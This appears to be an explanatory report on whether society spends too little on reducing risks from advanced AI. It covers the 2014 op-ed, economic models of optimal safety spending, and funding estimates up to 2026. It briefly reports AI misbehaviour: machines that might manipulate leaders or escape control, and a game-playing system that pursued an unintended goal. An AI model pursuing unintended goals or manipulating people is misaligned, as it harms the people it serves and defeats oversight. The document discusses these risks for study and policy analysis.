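# Does society invest too little in reducing risks from advanced AI, and what should individuals do?

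## The 2014 charge of complacency and how it can be tested

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence, not yet built, that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The worry that people might lose control of such machines is nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wondered whether people could keep thinking machines subservient by turning off their power. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described how machines that design better machines might leave human intelligence far behind. Few people made a career of studying this danger, and in the spring of 2014 four scientists publicly complained that society does far less about the risks of advanced AI than the size of those risks warrants. This report calls their charge the complacency claim. The four were the Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer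 scientist and co-author of a widely used AI textbook; and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very many deaths or worse. Existential risks are the catastrophic risks that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) wrote that existential risks "threaten the entire future of humanity". The distinction affects how much money a risk seems to deserve, because someone who counts only people now alive will value preventing extinction less than someone who also counts future generations.

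AI safety work is research, testing and policy work meant to lower catastrophic risk from AI. Capability work is research and development meant to make AI systems more powerful or useful. The two overlap, since a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell. Anyone who counts safety work therefore has to say how they separated the two. Writers also define "advanced" differently. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2015 report by a charity evaluator, used "high-level machine intelligence" for machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field.

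### What the four scientists argued

The Huffington Post published the op-ed on 19 April 2014 as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*, and The Independent ran it on 1 May, according to *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion*. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines* reports that Tegmark put the text together and recruited his three co-authors. The occasion was *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film about a machine superintelligence. The four feared that the film would tempt people to dismiss the subject as science fiction.

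The British version, *Stephen Hawking* in The Independent, began with recent progress: self-driving cars, a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the digital assistants on people's phones. It attributed this progress to an arms race in information technology and unprecedented investment. It said the benefits could be huge and might include an end to war, disease and poverty. It then turned to the dangers, starting with the nearest. Armed forces were already considering weapons that choose their own targets, and in the medium term AI might bring both great wealth and great economic dislocation.

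The long-term argument rests on the fact that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain. Machines that surpassed people could repeatedly improve their own design, as Good had suggested, and the transition might be explosive. Such machines might outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. According to the 2014 article, the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all.

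These premises are modest. The point about physics answers people who think superhuman machines are impossible, but it doesn't show when such machines might be built or how likely they are. The op-ed called an explosive transition "possible" without saying how likely it was. A charge of complacency also needs either a fair probability of disaster or stakes so large that a small probability is enough, and the op-ed relied on the stakes.

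The article answered "Wrong" to the suggestion that experts were surely doing everything they could to ensure a good outcome. It said that little serious research on these questions took place outside the non-profit world, where it named four institutes as examples: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had just helped to found. The American text, as reproduced by Wei in *We should take Skynet seriously* and quoted on the Future of Humanity Institute's website, has "small non-profit institutes". Hawking, Tegmark and Russell, who co-wrote the article, were not neutral observers of these groups. All three sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board, as Moss (2014) noted in an announcement for the university's philosophy faculty.

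The op-ed ended with a call for "all of us" to ask what we could do now to improve the odds. The American version added that this meant more than "scientists, industrialists and generals". The op-ed named no specific action, such as a sum to spend, a law to pass or a career to pursue, so readers supplied their own. MIT News summed it up as a call to spend more on studying the benefits and risks, and Moss as a call for more research. A reader who was neither a donor nor a scientist could have thought of political pressure instead.

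### The comparison with an alien arrival

The authors illustrated the accusation with a thought experiment. If a superior alien civilisation sent a message that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, people probably wouldn't just tell the aliens to call when they get here and promise to leave the lights on. Yet they thought this was more or less how the world was treating AI. Russell reworked the idea in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In that version, as retold in Time's profile *Stuart Russell*, the aliens email humanity with 30 to 50 years' notice and receive an out-of-office reply.

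The comparison shows that a distant date does not excuse inaction. Russell explained in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the right time to start worrying depends on both when a problem will arrive and how long a solution will take to prepare. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know beforehand how long the work would take.

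The alien and asteroid comparisons assume a threat that is known to be coming, but nobody has had a message announcing superhuman AI. Hodan Omaar (2023) used the alien comparison to attack this assumption in *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse Is As Preposterous As Preparing for an Alien Invasion*. She was responding to a later statement in which AI researchers and executives ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. She pointed out that many astronomers think intelligent aliens probably exist, and that Hawking had warned they might come as conquerors, yet no government restricts spacecraft or builds defences against them. In her view, the people who warned about AI had shown only that disaster was possible, not that it was probable.

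Omaar is right that the alien story assumes a probability it should have argued for. But her own parallel also has a weakness, because companies are paying to build advanced AI but nobody is paying to bring aliens to Earth. Russell made much the same reply to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had likened the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell wrote that a closer parallel would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe or eat there. A low probability might also justify the research that the op-ed found missing but not the slowdown that Omaar was arguing against. Slowing AI down would cost a great deal if the danger were imaginary, and the research is cheap by comparison.

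Unlike aliens, who would arrive whatever people did, AI has builders who choose its design and, to some extent, when it arrives. This further difference strengthens the case for preparing.

The comparison also assumes that people can prepare usefully before the danger arrives. This is harder to defend for AI than for an asteroid, whose path and mass astronomers can measure. Researchers who start decades early may study the wrong danger, or solve a problem that later engineers would have solved incidentally with better tools. Bostrom gave a partial answer in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He offered two reasons to push early. The first was to begin making progress on the control problem, the problem of getting a superintelligent system to do what people intend. The second was to recruit talented people who would be in place when the nature of the challenge became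 clearer. The second reason holds even if most of the early research turns out to be useless. Cotton-Barratt (2015) added, in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, that earlier work is better, other things being equal, because nobody knows when each risk will have to be faced, though it is hard to establish whether other things are equal.

### The size of the field in 2014

The four authors were right that very few people worked on the problem. Two of their four institutes barely existed. The founders of the Cambridge centre had announced it in November 2012, before they had premises or long-term funding, and it was running on seed money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. The Future of Life Institute grew out of a meeting of 33 people at Tegmark's home in the same month as the op-ed,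 and had no paid staff. The two older institutes, in Oxford and California, did almost all the work and together spent an estimated $1.75 million in 2014, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The estimate covers only organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, so it leaves out work on near-term AI policy and mainstream computer science on checking and controlling software, some of which may have been relevant. Bostrom told Kathleen Miles, in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, that "maybe six people" worked full time on the control problem. Industry had made at least one gesture, as Miles reported that Google set up a safety and ethics review board when it bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014.

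### Four claims in one

A small field does not by itself prove complacency. The Week reported that most full-time AI researchers at the time thought such fears were premature, and if they were right, six people may have been plenty. The charge of complacency combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- People worry too little. Polls and surveys can show how worried the public and AI researchers are. To call that level too low takes a separate estimate of the risk.
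- Too few experts study the problem. Counts of researchers and papers bear on this, and so do the reasons experts give for working on something else.
- Society spends too little money on it. This needs a count of spending and also a standard to hold the count against.
- Companies and governments do too little. The evidence here is their conduct, meaning the rules they adopt, the tests they run and the products they hold back.

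Concern, spending and conduct can each change without the others changing. In a later interview with Andy Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said that his 2014 book *Superintelligence* had achieved one of its aims, which was to draw more attention to the risk. He said the area now needed concern to be channelled constructively more than it needed a higher level of concern. A poll that finds widespread worry does not refute the complaint about spending. More spending would not settle the complaint about conduct either, since a company can pay for a large safety team and still release its product over the team's objections.

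### Three measures of under-investment

Under-investment means spending so little on reducing a risk that another dollar would bring more than a dollar of benefit. People base the claim that the world under-invests in AI safety work on at least three different comparisons.

One comparison is between actual spending and a calculated optimum. Let R(x) be the probability of catastrophe when society spends x dollars on safety work, and let V be the value in dollars of avoiding that catastrophe. One more dollar lowers the probability by a small amount, −R′(x), so its benefit is −R′(x) × V. If returns fall steadily as spending grows, the optimum is the x at which this benefit has dropped to one dollar. A society that spends less than this is under-investing. This is the most complete of the three comparisons, but it is also the hardest to carry out because nobody has observed R.

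Another test compares safety spending with capability spending. Tegmark made this comparison when he told the reporter that "almost all the resources" go into growing the power of the technology. The ratio is popular because it requires no estimate of probability, but it has no correct value. Safety research might be inherently cheap, because the talents Bostrom asked for in 2015 were mathematics, theoretical computer science and perhaps philosophy, which cost far less than computing hardware. Spending a hundredth as much on safety as on capabilities could then be ample, though even equal spending could be too little if the danger were great enough.

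The remaining comparison uses the marginal return, which is how much risk the next dollar or worker would remove, rather than the average so far. Bostrom reasoned this way in an interview with The Register (2015). He said more world peace would be great, but it was hard to see how three extra people or an extra million dollars would make a material difference to it, and research on the control problem looked to him like a better use of them. Three more people would have enlarged a field of six by half. This is the usual argument from neglectedness, the term for how few resources a problem receives relative to its size. It gives a reason to expect high returns but does not measure them, since three more people could also have achieved nothing.

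The measures can conflict, as an invented example shows. A country spends $1 billion a year on safety work and $100 billion on capability work. Its economists calculate that it should spend $5 billion on safety, assuming that the price of research stays the same. By that estimate, it spends a fifth of what it should, and the ratio of one to a hundred also looks lopsided. But if everyone able to do safety work is already employed doing it, another million dollars for research this year would mostly raise salaries and would prevent only $200,000 of expected harm. By the marginal measure, that million would be badly spent, although spending it on training new researchers might be worthwhile. If a slump then cut capability spending to $10 billion, the ratio would improve to one to ten, even though the country had no more safety researchers and spent no more on safety.

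The optimum and the marginal return lead to different conclusions in this example only because the economists drew the curve R wrongly. Both calculations would lead to the same conclusion if they used the true curve, so a conflict between them usually reflects a disagreement about what spending can achieve.

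## How much spending a cost-benefit calculation supports

The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to draw that curve and find the best point on it in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He needed estimates of the chance that AI kills the people now alive, the money value of preventing their deaths, and how much risk a given sum would remove. Governments have long used a figure for the value of preventing deaths. The other two inputs are guesses, and most objections to his answer concern them.

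### The price of avoiding a 1% risk

The value of a statistical life is the amount a government considers worth spending to prevent one expected death. It is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley write in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies mostly infer the figure from the extra wages workers earn in dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Jones uses $10 million.

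To remove a 1% risk of death, a person would pay 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $86,000. The payment protects perhaps forty remaining years of life, so people could spread it out. Over two decades it comes to $5,000 a year, which Jones rounds to 5% of GDP per person, though it is nearer 6%.

The $100,000 is what a person would be willing to pay to remove the whole risk, but a real programme would remove only part of it. Suppose a programme removes a fifth, so that the risk falls from 1% to 0.8%. Willingness to pay then drops to 0.2% of $10 million, or $20,000 per person. If it cost $30,000 per person, the programme would not be worth funding.

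Jones also applies the value of a life to a risk a hundred times larger than the risks of around 1 in 10,000 that economists used to estimate it from people's choices. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the smaller risk may not have $100,000 to avoid the larger one. His full model partly accounts for this, because in it each further dollar people give up hurts them more than the last.

Jones cites Covid-19 as evidence that societies do make sacrifices on this scale. The United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP, in economic activity that people gave up, to fight a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high, so he suggests that similar spending could be worthwhile. During the pandemic, he and two colleagues used the same method and found that people would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44%.

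The comparison is suggestive at best. Jones himself sees little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. The 0.3% is also a poor measure of what the sacrifice achieved, since it counts the people who died despite the precautions, not the people the precautions saved. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argues in his *Discussion* of Jones's paper (2025) that Covid deaths and the cost of shutdowns were well defined, while the danger from AI and the investment against it are both harder to specify.

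### Jones's model

In the full model, a typical person divides an income y between consumption c and spending on safety x, so as to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V.

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, and δ(x), written R(x) in the previous section, is the probability of extinction at the end of the period if people spend x on reducing the risk. V is the well-being the person can expect from the rest of life, and β discounts it because it comes later. The person should keep spending until the satisfaction lost with the last dollar equals the gain in expected future well-being, or u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

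Jones then has to choose a shape for the risk curve. He uses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending can remove, and α governs how fast the removable part shrinks as spending rises. In his baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half, so no amount of money can push the risk below 0.5%. He sets α by assuming that spending a year of the country's GDP on safety would remove half of the removable part, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75% (August 2025 slides). He also assumes that the danger arrives after ten years and that the remaining life of an average American is worth 180 times a year's consumption, which was $56,000 in 2023. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

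Under these assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. He then varies the assumptions one at a time.

| Change from Jones's baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
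| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

The best amount to spend can also be zero, if the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. In Jones's model, this happens if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, if spending can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, or if spending a year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable risk.

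To see how often such cases arise, Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of runs and zero in 33%. When he allowed initial risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the best amount was zero in only 13% of runs. In an interview with Dave Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right figure was at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

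### An error in the baseline figure

The 15.8% figure is inconsistent with the $10 million value of life on which it is based. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about 1.6 years' GDP, or roughly $136,000 per person. This lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The first dollars spent reduce risk the most, but even at that rate, $86,000 per person buys a reduction worth only about $35,000, so with these inputs the best amount to spend is nothing.

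The discrepancy arises because Jones treats the decade as a single period. He counts ten years of spending when calculating how much risk it removes, but only one year when weighing its cost against the value of a life, which he measures in years of consumption. His formula therefore understates the cost by a factor of ten. The same formula appears in both the March 2025 version of the paper and the August slides. A corrected version would also yield zero spending in well over a third of the simulations.

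The correction weakens the case for very large budgets, but the corrected formula still supports spending about 8% of GDP a year if the initial risk is 5% and everything else stays at the baseline. AI researchers' median answer to some survey questions about this risk was 5%.

A simpler rule doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. At the optimum, total spending per person equals the remaining risk, times the value of a life, times the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones offers 0.01% as a cautious guess for that last number. With a 1% risk, the rule gives 0.01 × 0.01 × $10 million, or $1,000 per person in total. Jones presents the same multiplication as support for spending 1.8% of GDP a year, but the $1,000 covers the whole period. Spread over ten years, it is $100 per person per year, or $34 billion a year for the United States, a little over 0.1% of GDP.

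The slides also call $100 billion a year "straightforward to justify". Over a decade that is $1 trillion, which would pay for itself if it removed about 3% of a 1% risk. Jones's baseline curve implies that it would remove only about 1% of that risk. On this curve, the first billions reduce risk only slightly more per dollar than the next trillion. Early spending in a small field may be much more productive than that, because a few good researchers cost little and might find the easy improvements first. Jones had no data on this, and chose the curve for convenience.

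### A programme that pays for itself

A simpler break-even calculation doesn't require a curve. Suppose the United States spends $2 billion a year on AI safety work on behalf of 340 million people, or about $5.90 each. At $10 million a life, the programme pays for itself if a year's spending prevents 200 expected deaths, which means cutting each person's risk of death by about 6 in 10 million. If AI poses a 1% risk of death to each person, each year's spending has to remove about one part in 17,000 of that risk.

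Many people who doubt most safety research would accept that it might achieve this much, and they should then agree that some spending is worthwhile. That doesn't commit them to $2 billion as the right amount, because the test compares the whole programme with no programme.

If the $2 billion cuts everyone's risk by 60 in 10 million, the benefit is about $20 billion, ten times the cost. But this total doesn't show whether $2 billion is the best amount to spend, because that depends on how much the last dollar reduces risk. If the first billion achieves 59 of the 60, the second brings a benefit of only $340 million, and the country should spend less. If each billion achieves 30, a third billion would probably be worth spending too.

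A programme can also pass a cost-benefit test and still be a poor use of the money. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), cites GiveWell's estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets saves a life from malaria. At that price, $2 billion would save 400,000 people. An AI programme that just broke even would, for the same money, save 200 Americans, or about 4,700 people if it protected the whole world equally. A government that puts its own citizens first could still reasonably fund the AI programme, but a donor who values all lives equally would need to believe that it does far better than break even.

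### Catastrophe prevention without future generations

Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord to derive a 17% chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years. If the risk is constant over time, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

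They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. They chose inputs that count against their conclusion: a value of $7 million per life, all costs paid at the start, all benefits arriving at the end, and a discount rate of 7% a year. The benefit is still $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today. If the risk falls by 0.5 percentage points, which they think is more realistic, and the assumptions about discounting and the value of a life are less severe, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

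Most of this money is for vaccines, protective equipment and a system for detecting new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. Very little is for AI safety and governance, which might take up to $10 billion. The evidence for the pandemic measures is stronger, because Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and the historical record gives some idea of how often such pandemics happen. Shulman and Thornley argue that reducing the risk of pandemics like Covid-19 would be enough to justify the cost of these measures. There is no such record for AI, but on their cautious assumptions, the $10 billion would break even if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

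They give little support for the figure of 0.1 percentage points. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This only restates the estimate. Their estimate is also far more optimistic than Jones's baseline curve, on which spending $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by less than 0.005 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the risks differ, but the estimated reductions are evidently more than twentyfold apart.

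The essay is more persuasive about future generations. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the long-run future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent so many future lives. Shulman and Thornley reply that this argument "overshoots", because a government that followed it would have to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. Cost-benefit analysis asks citizens to pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them, and American agencies already use it. Shulman and Thornley also expect it to reduce existential risk by almost as much as the longtermist approach would, because the most effective measures pass a cost-benefit test and further spending brings steeply diminishing returns. The main exceptions are projects such as refuges, which would save few people now alive but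 might let survivors rebuild civilisation. Even for these, if Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for the sake of later generations, the government would have $1.65 billion a year to spend.

### Accepting some risk for large gains

The calculation so far counts only the money spent on safety. Delaying AI to reduce the risk would also mean losing any benefits it would have brought during the delay. Jones studied this trade-off in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it, and they choose how long to use it.

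How long people in the model should use AI depends on how much they still gain from extra consumption once they are rich. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption. People should keep using AI until that multiple reaches ten, the ratio of the growth rate to the yearly risk. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, they should use AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being instead levels off towards a ceiling, which Jones considers more plausible, they should stop after 2.4 to 4.5 years, at a total risk of 2% to 4%. They should never start if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%.

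Longer lives change this result more than greater wealth does. In a second version of the model, people face a one-time risk that AI kills them when they adopt it. If well-being levels off as wealth grows, they should accept a risk of at most 2% to 5% in exchange for 10% growth. Even infinite wealth raises that limit to only 3% to 7%. But if AI also halves the ordinary death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, they should accept a risk of 25% to 30%. Jones's model treats a death from cancer as the same loss as a death caused by AI, so curing cancer can offset some of the risk from AI.

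Jones notes that many people regard a 10% chance that everybody dies as worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and so would accept less risk. The case for accepting risk is also weaker if the economy can grow without AI. When Houlden extended *The AI Dilemma* to let the economy grow at 2% a year even with AI off, the best period for running AI fell from 37 years to 15 in one case. Houlden also modeled a six-month pause for safety research that lowered the yearly risk by 5% or 10% of its level. The pause raised welfare only where people still gained a lot from additional wealth.

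*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a much more cautious result. In its model, a planner acting for society would accept an immediate risk of extinction only if it was below 0.28%. The planner would also give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to escape even the low level of risk that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated. Since the world spends almost nothing on AI safety, Growiec and Prettner call the under-investment "colossal". That conclusion goes further than their calculation, because the 10% is what the planner would pay to remove the risk completely, and nobody has a way to do that. It corresponds to the $100,000 in Jones's arithmetic, before he asks how much risk the money would remove.

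The earlier Jones paper includes no way to make AI safer, and the later one includes no choice about whether to build it, though real policy involves both. Lashkari pointed out that most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how fast companies develop AI. If they slow it, Jones's earlier results suggest that the lost benefits could be large, particularly if AI would have cured diseases.

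### What the money buys

Jones's simulations assume that spending a year's GDP could remove anywhere from 0% to 99% of the removable risk, a range that reflects how little is known about what the money would achieve. They leave out the possibility that the money does harm. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, observed that many people in the field accuse others in it of having made the danger worse. If some safety work does speed up the development of dangerous systems, risk could rise with spending over part of the range, and the first dollars might do more harm than good.

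Other modellers count computing power instead of dollars, which at least specifies what the resources are for. Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, imagines a company that gives 50% of its computing to making AI more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator then moves some computing from customers to safety, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during an 18-month burst of progress. In the model, this reduces a 25% chance of catastrophe to 14%, and a 75% chance to 51%.

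Those returns are very large for a modest sacrifice, but they depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces knowledge and how well that knowledge protects people. Gan describes the figures as a scenario built from judgements about risk, not as estimates. The model is more useful for deciding where the computing for safety research should come from. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time but also delays better products. Which source requires the smaller sacrifice depends mainly on whether customers could use the computing that the company would free after the burst of progress.

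### Probabilities without a record

Jones took his 1% from a cautious reading of surveys of AI researchers, many of whom gave much higher figures. Lashkari listed reasons to distrust such answers, including overconfidence and sensitivity to how a question is worded. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes Jones and others in this branch of economics for assuming that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking whether it would have reasons to help them.

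Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for machines that rapidly improve themselves far beyond human intelligence rests on growth assumptions with too little support. Innovation usually gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity between 1971 and 2014, for example, but by one estimate the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold over that time. If Thorstad is right, the scenario that Good described in 1965, one of the main routes to disaster, is less likely. But the calculation of what safety is worth needs only some route to mass death, and one of the two dangers that worry Jones, a person using AI to design a lethal virus, doesn't require runaway self-improvement.

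The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations will take time to adopt it, and they expect people to stay in control. They also reject using probabilities of catastrophe to set policy. An insurer can price car insurance from records of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards in the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more.

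Narayanan and Kapoor think the effects of policy are just as uncertain, and may even be the opposite of what was intended. For example, a government that restricted powerful AI to a few companies might make society more fragile. They prefer measures that help society withstand shocks whatever their source, and support public funding for research on AI's risks. Their objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt a precise optimum such as 15.8% of GDP, but a much weaker reason to oppose a research budget of a few billion dollars.

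Such a budget doesn't need a precise probability. Shulman and Thornley note that it is often enough for a risk to exceed some low value, and the $2 billion programme shows how low that value can be. A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide what to spend, and if it spends nothing, it is acting as though the benefit were too small to matter. Lashkari mentioned another approach from economics, in which people choose the option that does best under the worst of the probabilities they consider plausible. That rule would often favour spending more on AI safety, but also on reducing every other danger with a frightening worst case.

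### Whether tiny probabilities can justify anything

If cutting the risk by 6 in 10 million is enough to justify $2 billion, a critic may suspect that anyone can justify any project by guessing a small probability and multiplying it by a huge loss. That suspicion is well founded when the loss includes the whole future, but when only living people count, much smaller probabilities justify little spending. Bostrom considered a future in which a billion people live on Earth for another billion years, and calculated that lowering existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. For the 340 million Americans alive today, the same reduction would save 3.4 lives on average, worth $34 million, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving all of them would be worth $3,400 to the entire country.

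Thorstad's *Three mistakes* accepts the ethics behind Bostrom's kind of calculation but corrects its mathematics. Humanity faces existential risk in every century. To have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, it would have to reduce that risk to between one and two in a million per century and keep it there. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. The apparently tiny reduction in Bostrom's example therefore requires making humanity enormously safer, mostly in centuries that people now alive cannot control.

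Thorstad's other main correction is for background risk. Preventing one catastrophe saves less of the future if something else is likely to end it soon afterwards. He reworked an estimate that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would save years of life at $31 to $1,600 each. If total existential risk is 20% per century, the cost per year of life rises to between $12,500 and $625,000. If it is 1%, the cost hardly changes. People who think the world is very dangerous therefore have a weaker far-future case for reducing any single risk than they suppose.

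Defenders of the longtermist argument can answer that the present danger is temporary. If humanity survives a perilous century or two and the risk then falls to a permanently low level, the calculation again includes most of the future's value. Thorstad acknowledges this reply and examines it elsewhere. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) also rejects Thorstad's conclusion and defends an argument that starts from the possibility of 10^52 future people.

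This dispute has little effect on Jones's baseline or on Shulman and Thornley's case, which concern deaths over a decade or so among people now alive. Someone saved from AI by a safety programme might still die in a pandemic a few years later, but at the risk levels in those calculations, this possibility lowers the benefit by only a few per cent.

The critic still has a point that guesses alone don't justify spending. A hundred people could each name a danger and guess that $340 million would lower every American's risk of death by 1 in 10 million. Each project would just break even, and together they would cost $34 billion. To deserve funding, a project needs some evidence that its danger is real and that the money would reduce it. For AI, there is evidence that the danger is real. Shulman and Thornley describe a system that researchers trained to win a video game by reaching a coin at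 the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the system kept heading right. It had learned a different goal from the one they intended, and they found out only because they changed the game. Nobody has comparable evidence of how much each dollar of research lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

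## Counts of money, people and papers

Grantmakers expect to give nearly $2 billion to AI safety in 2026, which is close to the size of the invented programme in the last section. It is also about a thousand times what the two main institutes spent in 2014, when the four scientists made their complaint. Governments and companies spend additional money, but how much is hard to establish.

### Safety spending since 2014

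Most estimates of AI safety spending come from people in the field who add up published grants, and each person defines safety work differently.

| Year | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligence |
| 2017 | About $9 million | AI safety work worldwide |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good |
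| 2020 | $10 million to $50 million | Work to reduce existential risk from AI |
| 2023 | About $46 million | One foundation, Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 | About $120 million | The main grantmakers, four companies' safety teams and some academic research |
| 2025 | $566 million | Eight grantmakers, including some grants for other causes |
| 2026 | $1.85 billion | Thirteen grantmakers, mostly forecasts, including some grants for other causes |

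Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was probably the largest funder in 2023. The larger figure for that year adds about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gave away Jaan Tallinn's money, and about $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. It also includes $11 million for academic research and a guess of $32 million for the companies. The rows for 2025 and 2026 exclude companies.

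These changes in coverage exaggerate some of the growth but can't account for most of it. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building, more than seven times its 2023 figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund grew more slowly, from $33 million in 2023 to $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026.

The 2025 and 2026 totals are sums of the entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for charitable projects, last updated the list on 1 November and calls many of the numbers best guesses.

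| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the 2026 figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | All catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | AI safety, biological and cyber defence, and AI's effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Gifts by wealthy donors whom Longview advises |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | All its causes, including animal welfare |
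| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | $100 million | AI safety and governance, mainly in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly existential risk from AI |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | The first round of a new fund that pools several donors' money |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Urgent gaps in AI safety |
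| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million | Mostly AI safety |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | |

Some of this money appears in two rows. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes grants, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. It put about $2 million of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons and gave about $0.9 million to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Even leaving out BlueDot, Manifund, Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund entirely would lower the 2026 total by less than 4%.

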